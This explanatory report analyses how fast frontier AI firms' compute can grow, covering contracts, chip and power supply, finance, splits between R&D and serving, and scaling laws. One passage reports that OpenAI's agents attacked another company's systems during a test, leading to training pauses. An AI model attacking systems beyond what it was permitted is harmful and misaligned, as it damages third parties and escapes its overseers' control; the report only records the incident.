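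Some of the conditions may already have failed. On the day of Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the analyst Nick Patience wrote that Lambda had missed a lease deadline, which allowed Anthropic to terminate $34.9 billion of the contract. He also wrote that Nscale had not yet found financing. If this one analyst's account is right, nearly $80 billion of compute, or 9 percent of the early-November total, was in doubt within three weeks of the amended filing.

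### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Even if every contract holds, a firm can outgrow the world's supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it. If a firm starts with a share s, its compute grows by a factor g each year and the world's compute grows by a factor w, then

share after t years = s × (g / w)^t

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If a firm with 12 percent quadrupled its compute every year while world supply tripled, its share would grow by a third each year and reach half in about five years. In Epoch's own example, with the same growth rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent and would hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

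The result depends heavily on supply growth. The table shows how many years a firm with 12 percent of world compute would take to reach 50 percent.

| World supply grows | Firm grows 4× a year | Firm grows 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 5.0 years | never |
| 2.5× a year | 3.0 years | 7.8 years |
| 2.25× a year | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 1.7× a year | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |

Supply is more likely to follow the 2.5× row than the 3× row. The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth will approach the same rate. A stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 13 million were sold that year, would grow to 53 million in 2026 and 137 million in 2027. Its annual growth would slow from 3× to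 2.7× and then 2.6×.

OpenAI's plan for 2027 fits within this supply. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW and its compute per gigawatt keeps rising by a third a year, it would have about 20 million H100e, or 14 percent of the 137 million total. At the end of 2025 it had about 9 percent of all chips sold (the 10 to 15 percent above is a share of the chips in operation). If Anthropic had just as much compute, the two firms would still use less than a third of the total. World supply therefore need not stop either firm before 2028. It would become a limit around the end of the decade if both kept growing much faster than the rest of the market.

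#### The cost of continued growth

Once the leading firms hold most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that capital spending on AI was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion, almost 1 percent of world output, and that growing compute 4× a year from there would require spending to more than double annually. If performance per dollar improves by 30 to 49 percent a year, spending must grow 2.7× to 3.1× a year to quadruple the compute bought each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and between $7 trillion and $10 trillion in 2029. Epoch thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate the economy dramatically.

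Compute would keep growing even if spending did not. In the example above, 83 million H100e are sold in 2027. If spending then stays flat and performance per dollar improves by 30 percent a year, the world's stock grows about 1.8× in 2028 and 1.6× in 2029, ignoring retired chips. A firm that kept a constant share of the stock would see its compute grow at the same rates. That is much slower than the fourfold growth of recent years, but still faster than Moore's law.

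### Construction times

Larger projects take longer to build. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long a developer waits between planning a project and using the compute.

| Investment | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | about 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
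| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Epoch also assumed that investors, because returns are very uncertain, prefer to see what one round of expansion earns before deciding whether to fund the next. Longer construction delays the results of each round, and the delays accumulate. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing about 2.2× a year. If that trend continued, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

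OpenAI's spending has not slowed so far. The 2.2× trend would take its annual spending from roughly $13 billion in mid-2025 to about $29 billion a year later, but OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. This is only weak evidence against Epoch's argument, because most of the predicted delay comes at scales that no firm has reached.

Firms have also found ways to avoid waiting. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Anthropic leases buildings and power before it decides which chips to install. By the end of June 2026, it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub. They start between 2026 and 2028. Contrary to Epoch's assumption about investors, Anthropic is committing money long before it can know what the earlier rounds have earned.

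Even so, lead times limit how quickly any firm can change its plans. Plans for the next year or two therefore depend largely on sites already under contract and often under construction, while figures for 2030 mostly reflect what firms intend to build.

### Chips and memory

Dean's forecast depended on two late steps in chip production. The first is advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory and is done mostly by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The second is making high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. Dean expected capacity for each to double every year, but reduced this to 1.65× a year because newer chips are harder to make. Efficiency improvements of 1.35× a year raised the growth in computing power to about 2.25× a year.

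Actual growth has been about 2.5× a year since 2024, so packaging and memory limited production somewhat less than Dean feared, or chips improved faster. The manufacturers may also expand in bursts. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments in the third quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

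Dean expected a different limit, chip production, after 2027. AI chips used at most 3 percent of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, so for years manufacturers could make more of them by taking capacity from other products. As AI's share of those lines grows, less capacity remains to take. Dean expected growth in chip production to fall from 1.65× a year to about 1.25×. With efficiency still improving by 1.35× a year, the world's computing power would then grow only 1.7× a year. A firm that started with 12 percent of it and kept quadrupling its own compute every year would hold half in under two years.

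These estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that chips equivalent to between 20 million and 400 million H100s could be available for training by 2030. At growth of 4× a year, though, that twentyfold range amounts to only about two years of growth, so even a large error in estimating chip supply may shift the date of a limit by a fairly short time.

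### Power

AI's electricity needs are small compared with the US supply but large compared with the growth in that supply. Dean expected AI data centers in the United States to use about 50 GW by the end of 2027, around 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. Over the same period, US capacity would rise by about 70 GW, from 1.28 to 1.35 terawatts. If the US share of AI's power demand was five sixths in early 2025, the same share Dean projected for 2027, growth in AI would take more than half of that increase.

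A data center also needs a connection to the local grid. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, IBTimes UK reported. According to Epoch AI, large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, longer than most data centers.

Some developers are avoiding the wait by generating electricity on site. Anthropic plans to use dedicated gas-fired plants at some facilities, under contracts of up to 20 years with no cap on what it pays for fuel. Global Data Center Hub points out that such contracts let a developer borrow to build a plant that would otherwise have no certain customer. The contracts also commit Anthropic to a site for far longer than its five-year chip leases.

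On-site power adds to the price. Nscale's full campus in West Virginia, with 1.35 GW and its own power plant, is projected to cost $71 billion, or about $53 billion per gigawatt, compared with Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt for a typical site. Anthropic's contract there is roughly $16 billion per gigawatt a year, somewhat more than the $14 billion that OpenAI paid for its capacity in 2025. Firms can probably get much of the power they want if they pay enough, so the first effect of an electricity shortage may be less compute per dollar.

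### Finance

Anthropic had plenty of cash in late 2026. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held nearly $132 billion of it, according to thezvi. By the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit, and its November share sale raised about $81.3 billion more. These sums would cover its scheduled payments for the next year three times over.

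But Anthropic builds little of its capacity itself. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, so other companies have to finance the buildings and chips it plans to rent. The largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, provide much of that financing, and Epoch AI found that capital spending already takes up most of their operating profits. Their capital spending has been growing about 70 percent a year. Unless their profits grow as fast, these companies will have to borrow more or slow their spending.

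Smaller suppliers depend even more on lenders. Patience reported that unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, yielded around 15 percent in November 2026, and that Nvidia had promised only "disciplined and selective" support for such firms. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, claimed in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX rents out competing capacity, but Nscale's difficulty supports his claim.

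Chip suppliers have started to take on some of the risk. In October 2026, Broadcom and a group of banks and investment firms arranged a $63 billion deal in which a new company buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, if Anthropic fails to pay and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom covers the difference, up to about $43 billion. This guarantee lets lenders finance chips they might otherwise consider too risky. But trouble at Anthropic would also hurt Broadcom, which supplies the chips for Google's and Anthropic's expansion.

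A delay in one part of the build-out can delay funding for another. Amazon, for example, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion, but it releases the money in $5 billion portions as Anthropic reaches specified amounts of computing capacity, so a late site can delay the next portion.

### Revenue and compute

Most of the money for compute ultimately has to come from customers. Compute lets a firm serve more of them and build better models, which bring in revenue and persuade investors to fund further compute. For any firm,

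growth in compute spending = growth in revenue × change in compute spending per dollar of revenue

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14× while its compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from about $2 to 55 cents, so its compute spending grew 3.8×. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue growth slowed to 47 percent, from 144 percent in the second quarter, while compute spending rose 77 percent. This raised compute spending per dollar of revenue from 48 cents to 58 cents. Half of the quarter's compute spending went to short-term capacity, which costs more.

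If revenue kept growing 47 percent a quarter, it would still grow 4.6× a year. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's revenue would then total $193.6 billion over the following four quarters. If the quarterly growth rate instead kept shrinking by the same proportion as it did in the third quarter, they calculated that revenue would total $81.7 billion. Anthropic's scheduled payments of about $70 billion for the year would take 36 percent of revenue in the faster case and 85 percent in the slower one.

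The slower path would be a severe change, with Anthropic's revenue leveling off at about $21 billion a quarter, or $84 billion a year. Its scheduled payments from late 2027 to 2030 average $116 billion a year. Anthropic could cover the $32 billion annual shortfall from its reserves for several years, although it would also have wages and other costs to pay. It would probably receive most of the compute it had already contracted, but it would have little reason to sign for more and good reason to end the SpaceX deals. Because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, weaker revenue would mainly affect its compute a year or more later.

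Some of Anthropic's financing would also become more expensive if its revenue fell short. The company can issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes (debt that the holder can exchange for shares) to Broadcom to cover lease payments. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 15 percent below the market price.

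How much a revenue slowdown should lower a forecast depends on its cause. Anthropic says that demand exceeds its available compute. A November survey by the research firm Futurum found that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62 percent of companies using Claude and 37 percent of those using ChatGPT. If a lack of chips held revenue back in the third quarter, new capacity should restore growth. thezvi instead attributes much of the slowdown to unpopular Claude models and stronger competition from OpenAI. In that case, more chips alone would not help, and Anthropic could end up paying for capacity it cannot sell. Both causes probably played a part, since a firm can lose some customers to a rival while turning others away.

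### Compute that firms choose not to use for training

A firm may also have the compute it planned for but delay training with it. OpenAI did this in August 2026, after its agents attacked another company's systems during a test. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at a task) on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

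Short pauses make little difference to the long-run trend. At the recent growth rate of 5× a year in training compute, a two-week delay makes the largest training run on a given date about 6 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been, and a six-month delay makes it less than half the size. Neither delay would show up in a firm's compute budget, because the firm still pays for its chips and can use them to serve customers in the meantime.

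Longer pauses are harder for a firm to make alone. Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to pace its development of frontier AI, but thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless its competitors do too. Anthropic's contracts also give it a reason to keep going, since it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments even if it stops training.

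## How firms divide compute between research, training and serving users

Even when no training run is paused, customers compete with researchers for a firm's chips. A year in which total compute triples can therefore bring much less than three times as much compute for improving models:

growth in R&D compute = growth in total compute × (new R&D share / old R&D share)

If total compute triples in a year while the R&D share falls from 70 to 50 percent, R&D compute grows 3 × 50/70, or about 2.1×, and takes 10.9 months to double. A forecaster who looked only at total compute would have expected R&D compute to double in 7.6 months. The compute used to serve customers grows fivefold.

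### Research and customers

OpenAI's compute spending shifted toward serving users in 2025. Epoch AI based its 2024 estimate on press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, and recorded another $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. R&D spending was therefore $5 billion, or 74 percent of the $6.8 billion total. Epoch estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its $16.3 billion of compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, or about $8.2 billion each. Total spending therefore grew 2.4×, with R&D spending growing about 1.6× and inference spending more than quadrupling.

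OpenAI has not confirmed either split. The 2024 figures come from documents it showed investors that September, so they include projections for the last quarter. If OpenAI was spreading its research costs over four years, R&D spending would have been $7 billion in 2024 and would have grown even less in 2025.

Anthropic's spending shifted the other way. Its prospectus discloses total compute spending and the cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. From these figures, Tom's Hardware calculated that paying customers accounted for at most 44 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 percent a year later. These are upper limits, presumably because the cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute. Subtracting an estimate for free use of Claude as well leaves at least $1.20 billion in the first period and at least $5.93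 billion in the second for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. This remainder grew about 4.9× while total compute spending grew 3.8×, so its share of the total rose from 51 to 66 percent.

Because both remainders are minimums, the true growth could be higher or lower. For example, if a fifth of the cost of revenue in each period went to something other than compute, the remainder grew 4.6×, still faster than the total.

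| Firm and period | R&D compute | Compute for users | R&D share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Press reports and an assumption by Epoch |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8.2 billion | about $8.2 billion | about 50% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | at most $1.14 billion | at least 51% | Prospectus, with free use estimated |
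| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports of company projections |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $3.02 billion | at least 66% | Prospectus, with free use estimated |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Share-offering documents |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Share-offering documents |

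Epoch AI compiled full-year 2025 figures for Anthropic, and figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Subtracting Anthropic's first-half figures from its full-year figures leaves $2.9 billion for R&D in the second half, out of about $4.5 billion, or 65 percent. If both sources are right, most of Anthropic's shift toward R&D had happened by the end of 2025.

Anthropic's serving costs grew only 2.3× in a year when its revenue grew 14×. Claude became cheaper to run, but the low share of compute used for serving also reflects how Anthropic rationed scarce chips. The company does not disclose how it decides that allocation.

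The share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving users may have risen again in the third quarter of 2026. If all the short-term compute Anthropic bought was used to serve customers, serving accounted for at least half of its compute spending that quarter. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

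A firm's split of compute between training and serving users can change within a day. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that most of the million Amazon chips then running Claude served users, but that Anthropic trained on some of them in the evening and paused those runs during the day. A site's chip count is therefore a poor measure of how much training happens there.

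### Experiments and final training runs

Firms use only a minority of their R&D compute for final training runs, which produce the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that these runs made up 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that a model generates) and models that the firms never released.

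For the two Chinese firms, Denain and Wu took R&D spending from share-offering documents and estimated the cost of each final run from its size:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. The analysis compares a year of spending with the models released in a year-long window that began one quarter later, since firms pay for a model's development before its release. The result for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, but this figure is too low because the total still includes the research costs of those models.

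OpenAI's largest final training run was for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of roughly $400 million, out of about $500 million for all of OpenAI's final runs in the period. Using the low end of every range gives $130 million, and using the high end gives $1.2 billion.

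These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP probably differ somewhat. Chips sit idle more often during experiments because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so a dollar spent on experiments tends to buy fewer operations than one spent on a final run.

Firms that follow the leaders might need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax's higher share of R&D compute for final training runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three firms too few to test this. OpenAI's low share matters more for forecasting, because a firm that uses a tenth of its R&D compute on final runs could double their size by cutting experiments by a ninth, without increasing its budget.

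### How fast the largest runs have grown

In 2024 Epoch AI measured the growth of training compute for notable models in general, frontier models, the top language models and the top models within leading companies. All of these measures showed recent growth of 4× to 5× a year, which Epoch recommended as a baseline for forecasts before any adjustment for bottlenecks. Its current estimate is 5× a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4× to 6×. Over three years, the low end of that interval would make training runs 64 times as large, and the high end would make them 216 times as large.

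As of July 2026, the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, 28 months after GPT-4 came out. Its training compute was 25 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which implies growth of about 4× a year. If the largest run had grown 5× over the following year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. The lack of a larger known run is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because there may be larger runs that outsiders haven't been able to identify.

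The largest models are also not always the best ones. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of less than 1.6× a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly outperform the best models from competing firms. Forecasts that relate capability to training compute will therefore differ depending on whether they are based on the largest models or the most capable ones.

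Meanwhile, the firms' fleets kept growing. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed a training run the size of Grok 4's in about ten days. This assumes that the whole fleet could have worked on a single run, at a third of its peak 16-bit speed, which is itself half the 8-bit peak. Epoch concluded that firms had room to scale up their runs quickly once they had a reason to.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

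OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Earlier numbered GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much as the one before, and continuing that pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI attributes the likely decrease to a change in how developers divide compute within a training run.

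In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text in a very large dataset. Post-training then shapes how the model responds, partly through reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, found ways to use much more compute productively in post-training. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

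Epoch illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance after $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold reduction in pretraining is a rough figure, since Epoch estimated it from limited data and it varies between benchmarks.

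OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and suitable training data for either. Post-training a large model takes longer, and so do the experiments needed to get it right. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, particularly Anthropic, whose models had been better at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. A smaller GPT-5 was also cheaper to serve to users, although Epoch is unsure how much that influenced the decision.

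OpenAI's spending on development probably grew in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch put OpenAI's R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and, based on projections, about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Someone who tracked only final runs would have missed this growth and seen a decline.

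Epoch expected the decline to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training would soon be too large a part of the total to keep growing cheaply, and that OpenAI was adding many more chips. It also said that shortages of high-quality text or of reinforcement learning tasks could limit training runs. The July 2026 record of the largest known runs predates GPT-6, so it doesn't show whether the prediction was right.

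### Why growth from a small share runs out

Post-training compute could grow very fast because it started so small. Epoch cites an estimate that developers are increasing it tenfold every four months. The table applies that rate to a model whose post-training compute starts at 1 percent of its pretraining compute, which stays constant.

| Month | Post-training (pretraining = 1) | Whole run | Growth of the run in four months |
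|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1× |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 12 | 10 | 11 | 5.5× |

In the first eight months, post-training compute grows 100-fold while the whole run only doubles. The next tenfold increase in post-training compute makes the run 5.5 times as large, and later ones would multiply it almost tenfold every four months. Training compute that grows 5× a year grows only about 1.7× in four months, so Epoch estimated in September 2025 that post-training could not keep growing this fast for much more than a year.

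While reinforcement learning still takes little compute, models improve faster than their total training compute would suggest. A forecaster who fitted a trend to those months would attribute too much improvement to each unit of compute and overestimate the gains from later growth in compute. How much further reinforcement learning can improve a model depends on its returns to scale.

Reinforcement learning also yields fewer operations per dollar than pretraining, because much of the work is running the model to generate attempts. Denain and Wu assumed that chips achieve 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assumed 5 to 20 percent in their main text and even less in their appendix. As reinforcement learning's share of a run rises, the run's FLOP should grow more slowly than its cost.

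Shifts between the other uses of compute run out as well. If some use takes a share s of a firm's compute, moving everything else to it multiplies its compute by at most 1/s. A firm whose compute grows by a factor g each year would get the same increase from ordinary growth in

years = ln(1/s) / ln g

| Shift | Current or latest known share | Largest possible gain | Time to match it at 4× a year |
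|---|---|---|---|
| Customers to R&D, Anthropic | 66% | 1.5× | under 4 months |
| Customers to R&D, OpenAI | 50% | 2× | 6 months |
| Experiments to final runs, OpenAI | about 10% | 10× | 20 months |

No firm could reach these limits. Without customers, it would lose the revenue that helps pay for its chips, and without experiments, it would not know how to use a larger run well. Smaller shifts can still mislead a forecaster. If a firm quadruples its R&D compute in a year and also doubles the share that goes to final training runs, the compute for those runs grows eightfold. If R&D compute then keeps quadrupling each year but the share stays constant, a forecast that extends the eightfold growth for two more years will be four times too high.

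Anthropic's shift toward R&D cannot continue for long at its recent pace. The R&D share of its spending rose by a factor of about 1.3 in the year to the first half of 2026, and two more years at that rate would take it above 100 percent. If the share stops rising, R&D spending will grow only as fast as total spending.

### Inference that improves models

Firms also use some inference compute to develop new models. When a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to generate the data, or even to train the larger model. Epoch AI gives this as one reason training compute is hard to define. Leaving this compute out can make a training run look small even though it relied on an earlier, larger run.

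The compute one firm uses to serve users can also help train another firm's models. Denain and Wu recount Anthropic's report that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Anthropic's chips produced Claude's answers, so part of the compute behind MiniMax's models would not appear in MiniMax's budget.

Firms also use their models as research labour. Claude made more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The $5.93 billion that remains after serving customers includes the computing cost of this internal use. If that cost grew faster than the cost of training and experiments, the remainder's 4.9-fold growth overstates the growth in R&D compute as Epoch measures it at other firms.

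It may still be a reasonable measure of the compute that improves Anthropic's models, if an hour of Claude's work on research is worth about as much as the experiments the same chips could have run. Anthropic expects AI to become a large contributor to its research. According to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company warned in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. If it meets that threshold, moving chips from training runs to AI researchers could speed up development even as training compute grows more slowly.

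## Scaling laws: what more compute does to a model's performance

Once a firm has assigned compute to a training run, forecasters can use scaling laws to estimate how much better the resulting model will be. The best-tested of these laws predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss there is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50 percent, 2.3 if it was 10 percent, and zero if it was 100 percent. Researchers average the loss over many tokens. An average of 2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5 percent. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can know exactly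 how a writer will continue a sentence.

### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers in a network that training adjusts. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, in amounts from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each of three inputs, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

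loss ∝ N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters

loss ∝ D^−0.095, where D is the number of training tokens

loss ∝ C^−0.050, where C is the training compute, divided in the best way between the other two

These exponents are small. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent, and halving the loss takes roughly 10,000 times as many parameters. Tripling compute lowers the loss by 5 percent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11 percent. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the laws became influential because they held over many orders of magnitude, which let developers predict the performance of an expensive model from cheap ones.

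Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens of text.

### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were far too large for the amount of text they had seen. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

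L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training on finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The sum of the two terms is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

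The published values fit the experiments badly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs by reading positions and colours off a chart, and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and that the published β was rounded enough to distort the predictions.

| Symbol | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
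|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |

The correction matters most for the balance between parameters and data. At the scale of the largest models of 2022, the original values imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected values imply about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues also arrived at about 20 using two other methods. In one, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size reached the lowest loss for each amount of compute. In the other, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. They found with both methods that parameters and data should grow at nearly the same rate, so a developer with four times the compute should double each.

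To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The table shows the corrected formula's results for both models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from finite size (A/N^α) | 0.050 | 0.081 |
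| Loss from finite data (B/D^β) | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Reducible loss | 0.182 | 0.157 |

Most of Gopher's reducible loss came from too little training text rather than too few parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60 percent. By the formula, the better split between parameters and data reduced loss about as much as doubling the compute would have.

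Kaplan and colleagues had given different advice partly because of how they varied the amount of data. Training normally lowers the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and estimated the results of shorter runs from measurements taken partway through longer ones, before the learning rate had come down. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this made training on less data look worse than it was and biased the conclusions towards larger models. Most of the models in the 2020 study were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

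### What a year of budget growth buys

The formula gives loss in terms of parameters and data, but a forecaster starts from compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments), so C ≈ 6ND. For a given C, a larger model therefore means less data. The loss is lowest where a small shift between the two no longer helps, which happens when

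α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this with C ≈ 6ND gives the best model size and amount of data for each budget:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If these are put back into the formula, both terms shrink at the same rate, and so does their sum:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The exponent is −(0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or about −0.15, with the original values and −0.18 with the corrected ones. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on a different collection of web text, requiring α and β to be equal. It found 0.353 for both, which also gives an exponent of −0.18. The table shows how much of the reducible loss a year of growth removes.

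| Growth in training compute | Original values | Corrected values |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 8% | 9% |
| 2× | 10% | 12% |
| 3× | 16% | 18% |
| 4× | 19% | 22% |
| 5× | 22% | 25% |
| 10× | 30% | 34% |

Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.02 for both α and β. Moving both up or both down by two standard errors puts the gain from tripling compute between 16 and 20 percent, so the statistical uncertainty is small.

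Each row applies to any year in which compute grows by that factor, however large the run already is. Steady proportional gains therefore require compute to grow exponentially, and a fall in the growth factor reduces the gains immediately. Suppose a firm's largest training run grows from 100 units of compute to 300 and then to 900. In the third year growth slows to 1.7×, bringing the run to 1,530. The firm has added 630 units, more than in any earlier year, but the percentage reduction in loss is only about half the previous year's. If the firm had instead kept adding 600 units a year, its growth factor would have fallen to 1.67, then 1.4, then 1.29. On the original values, the yearly reduction in loss would have fallen from 16 percent to 8, 5 and 4 percent.

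Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made a broader argument from the same mathematics in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Ord concludes that the laws show "poor but predictable scaling". He argues that AI has improved quickly because firms have increased its inputs enormously, while progress per unit of compute has been slow. He adds that better methods have reduced the compute needed for a given result without changing how steeply that requirement rises as results improve.

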